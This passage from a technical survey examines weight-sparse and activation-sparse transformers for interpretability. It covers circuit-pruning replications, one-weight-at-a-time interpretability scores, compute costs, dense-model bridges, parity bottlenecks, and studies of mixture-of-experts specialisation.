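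Part of the problem may come from how the replication was done. Gao and colleagues fixed removed nodes at their averages, but the researcher set them to zero, which gave smaller circuits. The researcher acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. In the main tests, the normalisation layers could also amplify the remaining nodes. Limiting these layers, as Zhang did, made the circuits larger. It improved the circuits' performance on the new sentences in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one.

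Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits were not fully faithful. One part of a stricter test, called causal scrubbing, replaces the activation of each supposedly irrelevant node with its activation on another, randomly chosen text. Even this part was much harder for their circuits to pass than a test that fixes those nodes at their averages. The replication's results are therefore a good reason to doubt a circuit if the only evidence for it is its small size and good performance. They are weaker evidence against the explanation of the bracket counter, because that explanation correctly predicted mistakes by the full model.

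The researcher criticizes only the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about whether training with sparse weights is promising. The researcher suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. One option for the measure is to remove random or deliberately damaging subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, much as Braun and colleagues do with supposedly unimportant parts of a dense model's weights. A circuit that works only because of one lucky combination of removals would fail this test.

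### Testing one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to work with the full model instead of extracting a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed only one weight from the model and asked whether a short description could specify when that weight matters.

The researchers first ran the model with and without a given weight and recorded how much the predictions changed at each token. They then gave the places with the largest changes to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters. Each description is a short Python function that takes a token and its neighbours and returns true or false. For example, one function returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

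To test a description, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed the weight everywhere except where the function answered yes. They calculated

recovery = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight restored there) / (rise in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

They then restored the weight only where the function returned no, and called that result the inverse. A good description has a recovery close to 1 and an inverse close to 0. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. For the weight above, restoring it on "import" and "from" undid all of the change in the loss, and restoring it everywhere else undid none.

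A weight counts as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The second condition excludes descriptions such as "every token", which would have perfect recovery without explaining anything. A function that returned true for a random half of the tokens would have a recovery and an inverse of about 0.5, so it would score 0.5 and fail.

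Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. The first, from Gao and colleagues, has about 99% of its weights at zero. The second and third came from the replication and have the same architecture, but one is sparse, with about 98% of its weights at zero, and the other is dense. The fourth was Pythia-70M, a small dense model. The table shows the share of sampled weights that passed.

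| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Robust over ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

For the last column, they scored each description on ten more samples of text and accepted the weight only if its average score was reliably high. Of the weights that had passed on new text, this removed roughly half in the sparse models and more than 80% in the dense ones.

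The paper's abstract reports that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights are interpretable. That range matches none of the columns, and the paper does not explain it. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which are the results on new text in the second column. Both ends of the newer range fall between the results on new text and the robust results. The robust rates of 15.0% and 9.6% are the safest to use because they depend least on the researchers' choice of text.

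The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Switching to a different one changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The comparison puts dense models at a disadvantage, because each of their weights usually has a smaller effect, which is difficult to separate from noise. But the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights were robustly interpretable.

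Descriptions based only on nearby tokens will miss weights whose role depends on meaning or on distant text. For example, one weight in the circuit for closing strings makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote too early. The best score for a description of this weight was −0.98 using only the current token, and rose to 0.83 when the description could also use the previous eight tokens.

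A neuron's weights can also reveal distinctions that its activation doesn't, because the activation combines all the inputs into one number from which a reader can't recover their separate contributions. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues appears to detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones respond to numbers with one, two or three digits. A neuron in the replication's sparse model is strongly active on verbs such as "whispered" and "announced", so someone looking only at its activations might call it a speech detector. Its weights show that separate inputs also suppress it on "thought" and "believed".

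These descriptions specify when a weight matters but not what it does. For example, "the current token is 'import'" leaves open which prediction the weight changes and how. Even in the better model, 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass the robust test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim can say that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have an explanation only because they count the zero weights, which need no explaining, as trivially interpretable.

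### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Nearly all of this computation is multiplication by zero, which modern AI chips can't easily skip because they get their speed from moving and multiplying matrices in large blocks. A block of 128 by 256 has 32,768 weights. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and these are scattered evenly, about 33 weights in the block are nonzero, so the chip can't skip it.

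The chip's other circuits can handle the nonzero weights one by one, but on Nvidia's H100 the units for dense multiplication are about 16 times as fast. Gao and colleagues found that the slower circuits were better only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Training also requires extra computation, because the optimiser has to calculate a change for every weight, including the zeros, before the weights to keep can be chosen.

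Better software could reduce the difference, but Gao and colleagues think unstructured sparse weights can never be as efficient as dense ones, because routing individual weights takes up chip space that could otherwise be used for arithmetic. They don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way. In a summary of the work, Gao gives the main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. A year later, Barez and colleagues still described the inefficiency, and the loss of readable circuits in larger models, as unsolved problems.

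### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model would be useful despite the extra compute it needs if it helped explain a dense one. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing four-layer dense model. Before each attention and MLP layer, they added a bridge that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

One part of the training objective makes these translations accurate. Another trains hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a single bridge and finish in the other, to match the original dense model's final predictions. This encourages the two models to do corresponding work at each layer, since a hybrid run would otherwise fail after the switch.

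The researchers then used a sparse model to control the dense one. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they set the channel that records the quote type to the value it would have for a single quote. The bridge converted this edit into a change in the dense model's activations, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second experiment, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

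In these experiments, which covered two channels the researchers picked by hand, the translated changes affected the dense model in the expected way. The dense model could still compute the type of quote through a different and more complicated circuit. Training had also pushed the sparse model to match this particular dense model, so the results provide little evidence about whether sparse and dense models develop similar circuits when trained separately. Gao and colleagues do report that separately trained sparse and dense models have difficulty predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models do, but different circuits could produce this similarity in behaviour.

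Research on sparse attention suggests that the circuits may differ considerably. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), trained dense models received further training that limited which tokens attend to each other but did not make the weights sparse. In GPT-2, the circuits before and after this training overlapped by only about 40 to 50%. According to the paper, this suggests that the training reorganised the computation into simpler paths. The low overlap also means that a readable circuit in the new model may not describe the original one.

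The overlap between circuits is difficult to measure. Sheng and Fu (2026) found this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using small transformers that predict steps in mathematical proofs. They compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each model, they selected the ten attention heads that seemed most important to a task, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number of distinct heads across the two lists. The average was 0.666, about the score of two lists that share eight of their ten heads.

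Most of this agreement came from how the method handled ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the method always chose the ones that came first in the model's numbering, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head out of ten. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups chosen at random with a preference for high scores.

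Comparing two circuits requires a random baseline and a stated rule for ties. Without the baseline, even the overlap between two circuits extracted from the same model can be misleading. Sheng and Fu found an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between repeated extractions, but at 75% sparsity, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

Some nodes extracted from the sparse model did have a specific role, however. They appeared in the circuits for proofs that combined two kinds of step but not in the circuits for either step alone. Removing them lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single steps stayed above 99%. Sheng and Fu's sparse model also kept a quarter of its weights, about 250 times the share kept in the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues. Those models may therefore not show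 the same low overlap with a dense model.

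## Sparse weights and sparse activations in the same model

A zero activation removes all of a unit's outgoing connections for the current input only, while a zero weight removes a single connection whatever the input. A model can use both, and the reductions multiply. Suppose 2,000 units feed 5,000 others through a matrix of 10 million weights. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 10,000 connections remain. If one in four of the 2,000 units is also active on a given token, about 2,500 of those connections carry a signal, or one in 4,000 of the original total.

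This calculation assumes that the nonzero weights are spread evenly across units, regardless of how often each unit is active. Training could easily break that assumption by concentrating the few nonzero weights on the units that are active most often. In the extreme case, the same 500 units would have all the nonzero weights and be active on every token, so all 10,000 connections would always carry a signal.

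### Activation limits in weight-sparse transformers

The models that Gao and colleagues trained with one nonzero weight in a thousand also have sparse activations. The models keep the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, writes to it or computes intermediate values. With 2,048 residual channels, an MLP layer can read from at most 512 of them on any token. The residual stream has no such limit. The usual layer normalisation would make zeros nonzero by subtracting the average, so the models use a version that only rescales.

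In one experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the limit on nonzero activations while keeping the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights constant. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between good predictions and small circuits. Too much worsened it, eventually giving worse predictions and larger circuits than other settings did. A very tight limit may force the model to merge or drop features needed for the same token, much as an SAE does when its L0 is too low.

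Sparser weights also made the residual stream sparser, as measured by kurtosis, although the training objective didn't reward this. This is probably because each channel receives fewer contributions. If every neuron in a layer is active on a quarter of tokens, independently of the others, a channel with eight neurons writing to it receives nothing from the layer on 10% of tokens (0.75⁸), compared with 56% for a channel with two (0.75²). In a dense model, thousands of neurons write to every channel, so each channel receives something from the layer on almost every token.

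Gao and colleagues also report that sparse weights allow more units to be active before features become polysemantic. Their limit of one in four active units is 256 times the Sparse Transformer's limit of eight neurons in 8,192. The claim is plausible because a neuron with only a few incoming weights has few ways to respond to unrelated things. But the evidence is the same comparison of prediction quality with circuit size, which does not directly measure how many features each unit responds to.

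As the previous section noted, the units in a circuit were easier to reduce to on-off switches when the model had more nonzero weights. This may be because a model with very few connections stores more information in the strength of each activation.

All these results come from one group's experiments on small models trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues also warn that settings varied between experiments, which makes numbers from different plots hard to compare.

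### Networks built to resist noise

*How Can We Be So Dense?* combined sparse weights with k-winners in 2019. Each unit in a sparse layer received connections from a random set of units, and this set stayed the same throughout training. Training could adjust the strength of the connections but not which units they linked, whereas in the models from Gao and colleagues it determines both.

The aim was to make networks less sensitive to noise. Suppose a unit has nonzero weights on w of its n inputs, and a inputs are active at random. The probability that exactly b of the active inputs meet a nonzero weight is

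C(w, b) × C(n − w, a − b) / C(n, a)

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n. If w and a are both 4 and the unit responds to two or more matches, a random input sets it off 16% of the time when n is 20, but only 0.18% of the time when n is 200. If half the inputs are active instead, the figure is about 70% at either size. A unit in a large, sparse layer can therefore tolerate the loss of half its pattern and still rarely respond by accident.

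On clean images of handwritten digits, the sparse network with one convolutional layer was slightly less accurate than the dense one, at 98.4% against 99.1%. But across all the noise levels tested, it classified more images correctly in total, 100,306 against 74,569. With two convolutional layers, the sparse network's lead was smaller, at 103,764 against 97,040. The convolutional filters kept dense weights, so only the layer after them had both sparse weights and sparse activations. The tests measured accuracy and robustness, but not whether the units were easier to interpret.

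### Parity bottlenecks

A more recent design for interpretable transformers makes only the activations sparse. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) insert a bottleneck before every MLP layer. Like an SAE, the bottleneck rewrites the layer's input as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, but the model has to compute with the result.

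The dictionary is fixed in advance. A short calculation converts a feature's index number into a direction, and almost every direction has an entry of +1/√d or −1/√d in each of the d residual channels. The calculation guarantees that any two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.045 in the model with 2,048 channels. The chip can recompute directions as needed, so it doesn't have to store the dictionary or load it from memory.

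Mack and colleagues treat weight-sparse models as a separate line of work. They estimate that their 1.3-billion-parameter model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar ability, far less than the 100 to 1,000 times that Gao and colleagues report for weight-sparse models. Part of the increase comes from extra text, since the model needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as a dense model trained on 3 billion. Their model's features did at least as well as SAE latents on probing tests and better on tests of absorption and steering. But because almost every feature involves every channel and the MLP weights are dense, the design doesn't limit how many features affect each neuron.

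### Experts as blocks of silent neurons

Mixture-of-experts models use few of their weights on each token, yet almost all their weights are nonzero. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, show that such a layer is equivalent to one wide MLP layer with sparse activations. The layer's output is

y = Σ ωⱼWⱼzⱼ

where zⱼ is the list of activations in expert j, Wⱼ holds that expert's output weights, and ωⱼ is the factor that the router assigns to it. The factor is zero for every expert the router did not choose. If all the experts' neurons are placed side by side and multiplied by their factors, the result is one long list in which whole blocks are zero.

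In one mixture-of-experts model, the router selected two of eight experts with 2,048 neurons each, which left 12,288 of the 16,384 neurons inactive. With the usual smooth activation function, an average of about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts were nonzero. Replacing that function with ReLU reduced the average to about 166.

A neuron in an unchosen expert is inactive because the router didn't select that expert. The neuron's own weights don't explain its inactivity, since it might have responded strongly if the model had run it. The router uses another dense matrix to compute a score for each expert from the whole residual stream, then picks the experts with the highest scores.

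### Weight sparsity that changes with the input

Some engineers describe activation sparsity as a kind of weight sparsity. *DuoGPT* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls it "dynamic structured weight sparsity". When a matrix multiplies a list of activations, each activation multiplies one column of weights. If the activation is zero, the column adds nothing to the result and the chip can skip it, as if all its weights were zero.

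This account is accurate for the arithmetic on one token but incomplete for memory. The whole matrix has to stay available because nobody knows in advance which columns the next token will use. Yin and colleagues therefore also prune weights permanently. In a version of LLaMA-2-7B with half the activations and half the weights set to zero, the chip had to load at most about a quarter of the weights for a token, as expected if the two kinds of zeros are independent. The share could have been close to half if the surviving weights had been concentrated in the active columns. The method was designed for speed, and with it the model ran about 1.4 times as fast as the dense version.

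The description no longer holds when the goal is to understand the whole network. Take a matrix with rows (2,3) and (5,7). On the input (1,0), it acts like a matrix with rows (2,0) and (5,0), and on (0,1), like one with rows (0,3) and (0,7). Each of these inputs uses only half the weights, but predicting the output for every input requires all four. In a larger matrix where each column is active on a random half of tokens, ten tokens are enough to use 99.9% of the columns at least once.

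An inactive unit removes its whole column of the weight matrix from the computation, so every active unit remains connected to every unit in the next layer. A column is also known to be idle only on the inputs that someone has checked. A zero weight establishes that one unit has no direct effect on another through that matrix on any input.

### Sparse attention

Attention patterns can cause a similar confusion because researchers often call the fractions of attention that a token gives to earlier tokens "attention weights". The model recomputes these fractions for each text, so they are activations in the sense used here. In a sparse attention pattern, most of them are close to zero. Barez and colleagues therefore list attention-sparse training as a separate category from feature-sparse and weight-sparse training.

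Sparse weights don't guarantee sparse attention. In the bracket counter from Gao and colleagues, one head has sparse weights but attends about equally to every token because it computes an average. Conversely, the further training of GPT-2 described in the previous section limited which tokens attend to each other but left the weights dense.

In ordinary attention, the fractions a head assigns to tokens add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Some of the models from Gao and colleagues avoid this with an attention sink, a learned constant that takes a share of the attention without contributing a value. If the sink has a score of 5 and ten tokens each have a score of 0, the tokens together receive 10/(e⁵ + 10), or about 6% of the attention, and the head adds almost nothing. If one token's score rises to 8, that token receives about 95%. The researchers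 found that sinks gave cleaner attention circuits with little effect on the loss.

### Are experts easier to interpret?

Routing could make neurons easier to read by giving unrelated inputs separate sets of neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers. It compared a dense network with networks of the same total size divided into 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts represented fewer features per dimension, so they had less superposition. But the dense network represented more features and reconstructed them more accurately, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Part of the reduction in superposition therefore came from leaving features out. The paper also uses "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap little, which does not require any neuron to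 match a single feature.

Yang and colleagues trained language models on records of chess games and scored the models' neurons on two measures that Karvonen and others had used for chess SAEs. The measures are coverage, which is how well the best neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction of the whole board. Their own design, MoE-X, has ReLU experts and a router that favours the experts with the fewest active neurons.

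| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 design) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Switch, an ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| PEER, with many tiny experts | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, also with many small experts (better of two versions) | 0.312 | 0.528 |

Switch beat the dense model, but PEER and Monet did worse than it, so dividing a layer into experts is not enough. Switch also had more neurons, because the comparison matched only the number that run on each token. Its best detector was chosen from 16,384 neurons, and the dense model's from 4,096. In the same paper, widening a dense model also raised coverage. Most of MoE-X's gain in reconstruction over Switch came from ReLU, which raised the score to 0.829 with an ordinary router. Sparse activations inside the experts therefore contributed more to that gain than the new router did.

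*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports a similar result in larger models. The study tested how well single neurons and small groups of neurons could identify each of 58 concepts in 12 models. Single neurons in experts often did nearly as well as groups, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts on each token.

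However, the method favours experts. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, then reported the best expert for each concept. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept. In a model that runs 6% of its experts at a time, an average expert would receive about 300 of these, leaving about 75 for the final test. The highest of many scores on such small samples will often be partly luck, and sparser routing makes this worse because there are more experts and each receives fewer tokens. The router has also done some of the sorting before the neuron is tested, a concern inneratom-ai also raised about Goodfire's neurons.

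Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts by giving a language model the passages where each expert's output was largest and having it write a one-sentence description. Most labels were good enough to separate new passages of this kind from other text with an F1 score above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE, an open-weight model, closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The researchers concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks more than in broad subjects.

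In a check on 30 OLMoE experts, each expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word on prompts written to fit its label. This test is less demanding than it looks, because OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token, so an expert needs to do little more than be chosen. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, which is less often than the 87.5% expected from choosing eight of 64 at random. The useful evidence is that the router consistently chose the expert on the matching prompts.

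In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion by studying what makes the router choose an expert. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE latents that best predicted the choice and sorted the latents' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one coherent subject should have all its latents in one group. On average, an expert's latents fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with 16.6 for latents assigned to groups at random. Experts were thus more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject. The count depends on how finely the groups divide meanings, since an expert that handles medicine could reasonably cover separate groups for anatomy and diseases.

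Lasy and colleagues explain the mixture with the argument used to explain superposition in neurons. Unrelated features rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Training also usually rewards the router for spreading tokens evenly across experts, so if a batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to divide each subject among several experts.

The two studies can both be right about OLMoE. A label based on an expert's largest outputs may accurately describe its most distinctive function while omitting many other reasons the router selects it. Descriptions of neurons based on their strongest activations have the same limitation.

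*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) is more sceptical. Because the router only multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, tokens with similar residual streams go to similar experts. Explaining why an expert receives certain tokens therefore requires explaining why the model represents those tokens similarly. Wang and colleagues found prompts on unrelated subjects that used nearly identical experts in deeper layers, although the choices of expert diverged once the model began to write its answers.

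Making experts extremely small does not guarantee that they are interpretable. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses rank-one experts, which can each write in only one direction. The paper calls them monosemantic by construction but classes only 15% as specialists in a recognisable category such as time, geography or finance. An expert with one output direction can still respond to several unrelated inputs.

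The experts in these studies did not have sparse weights. Gao and colleagues propose combining experts with sparse weights in future models. They suggest that running only some experts at a time could let a model keep more nonzero weights without mixing computations.
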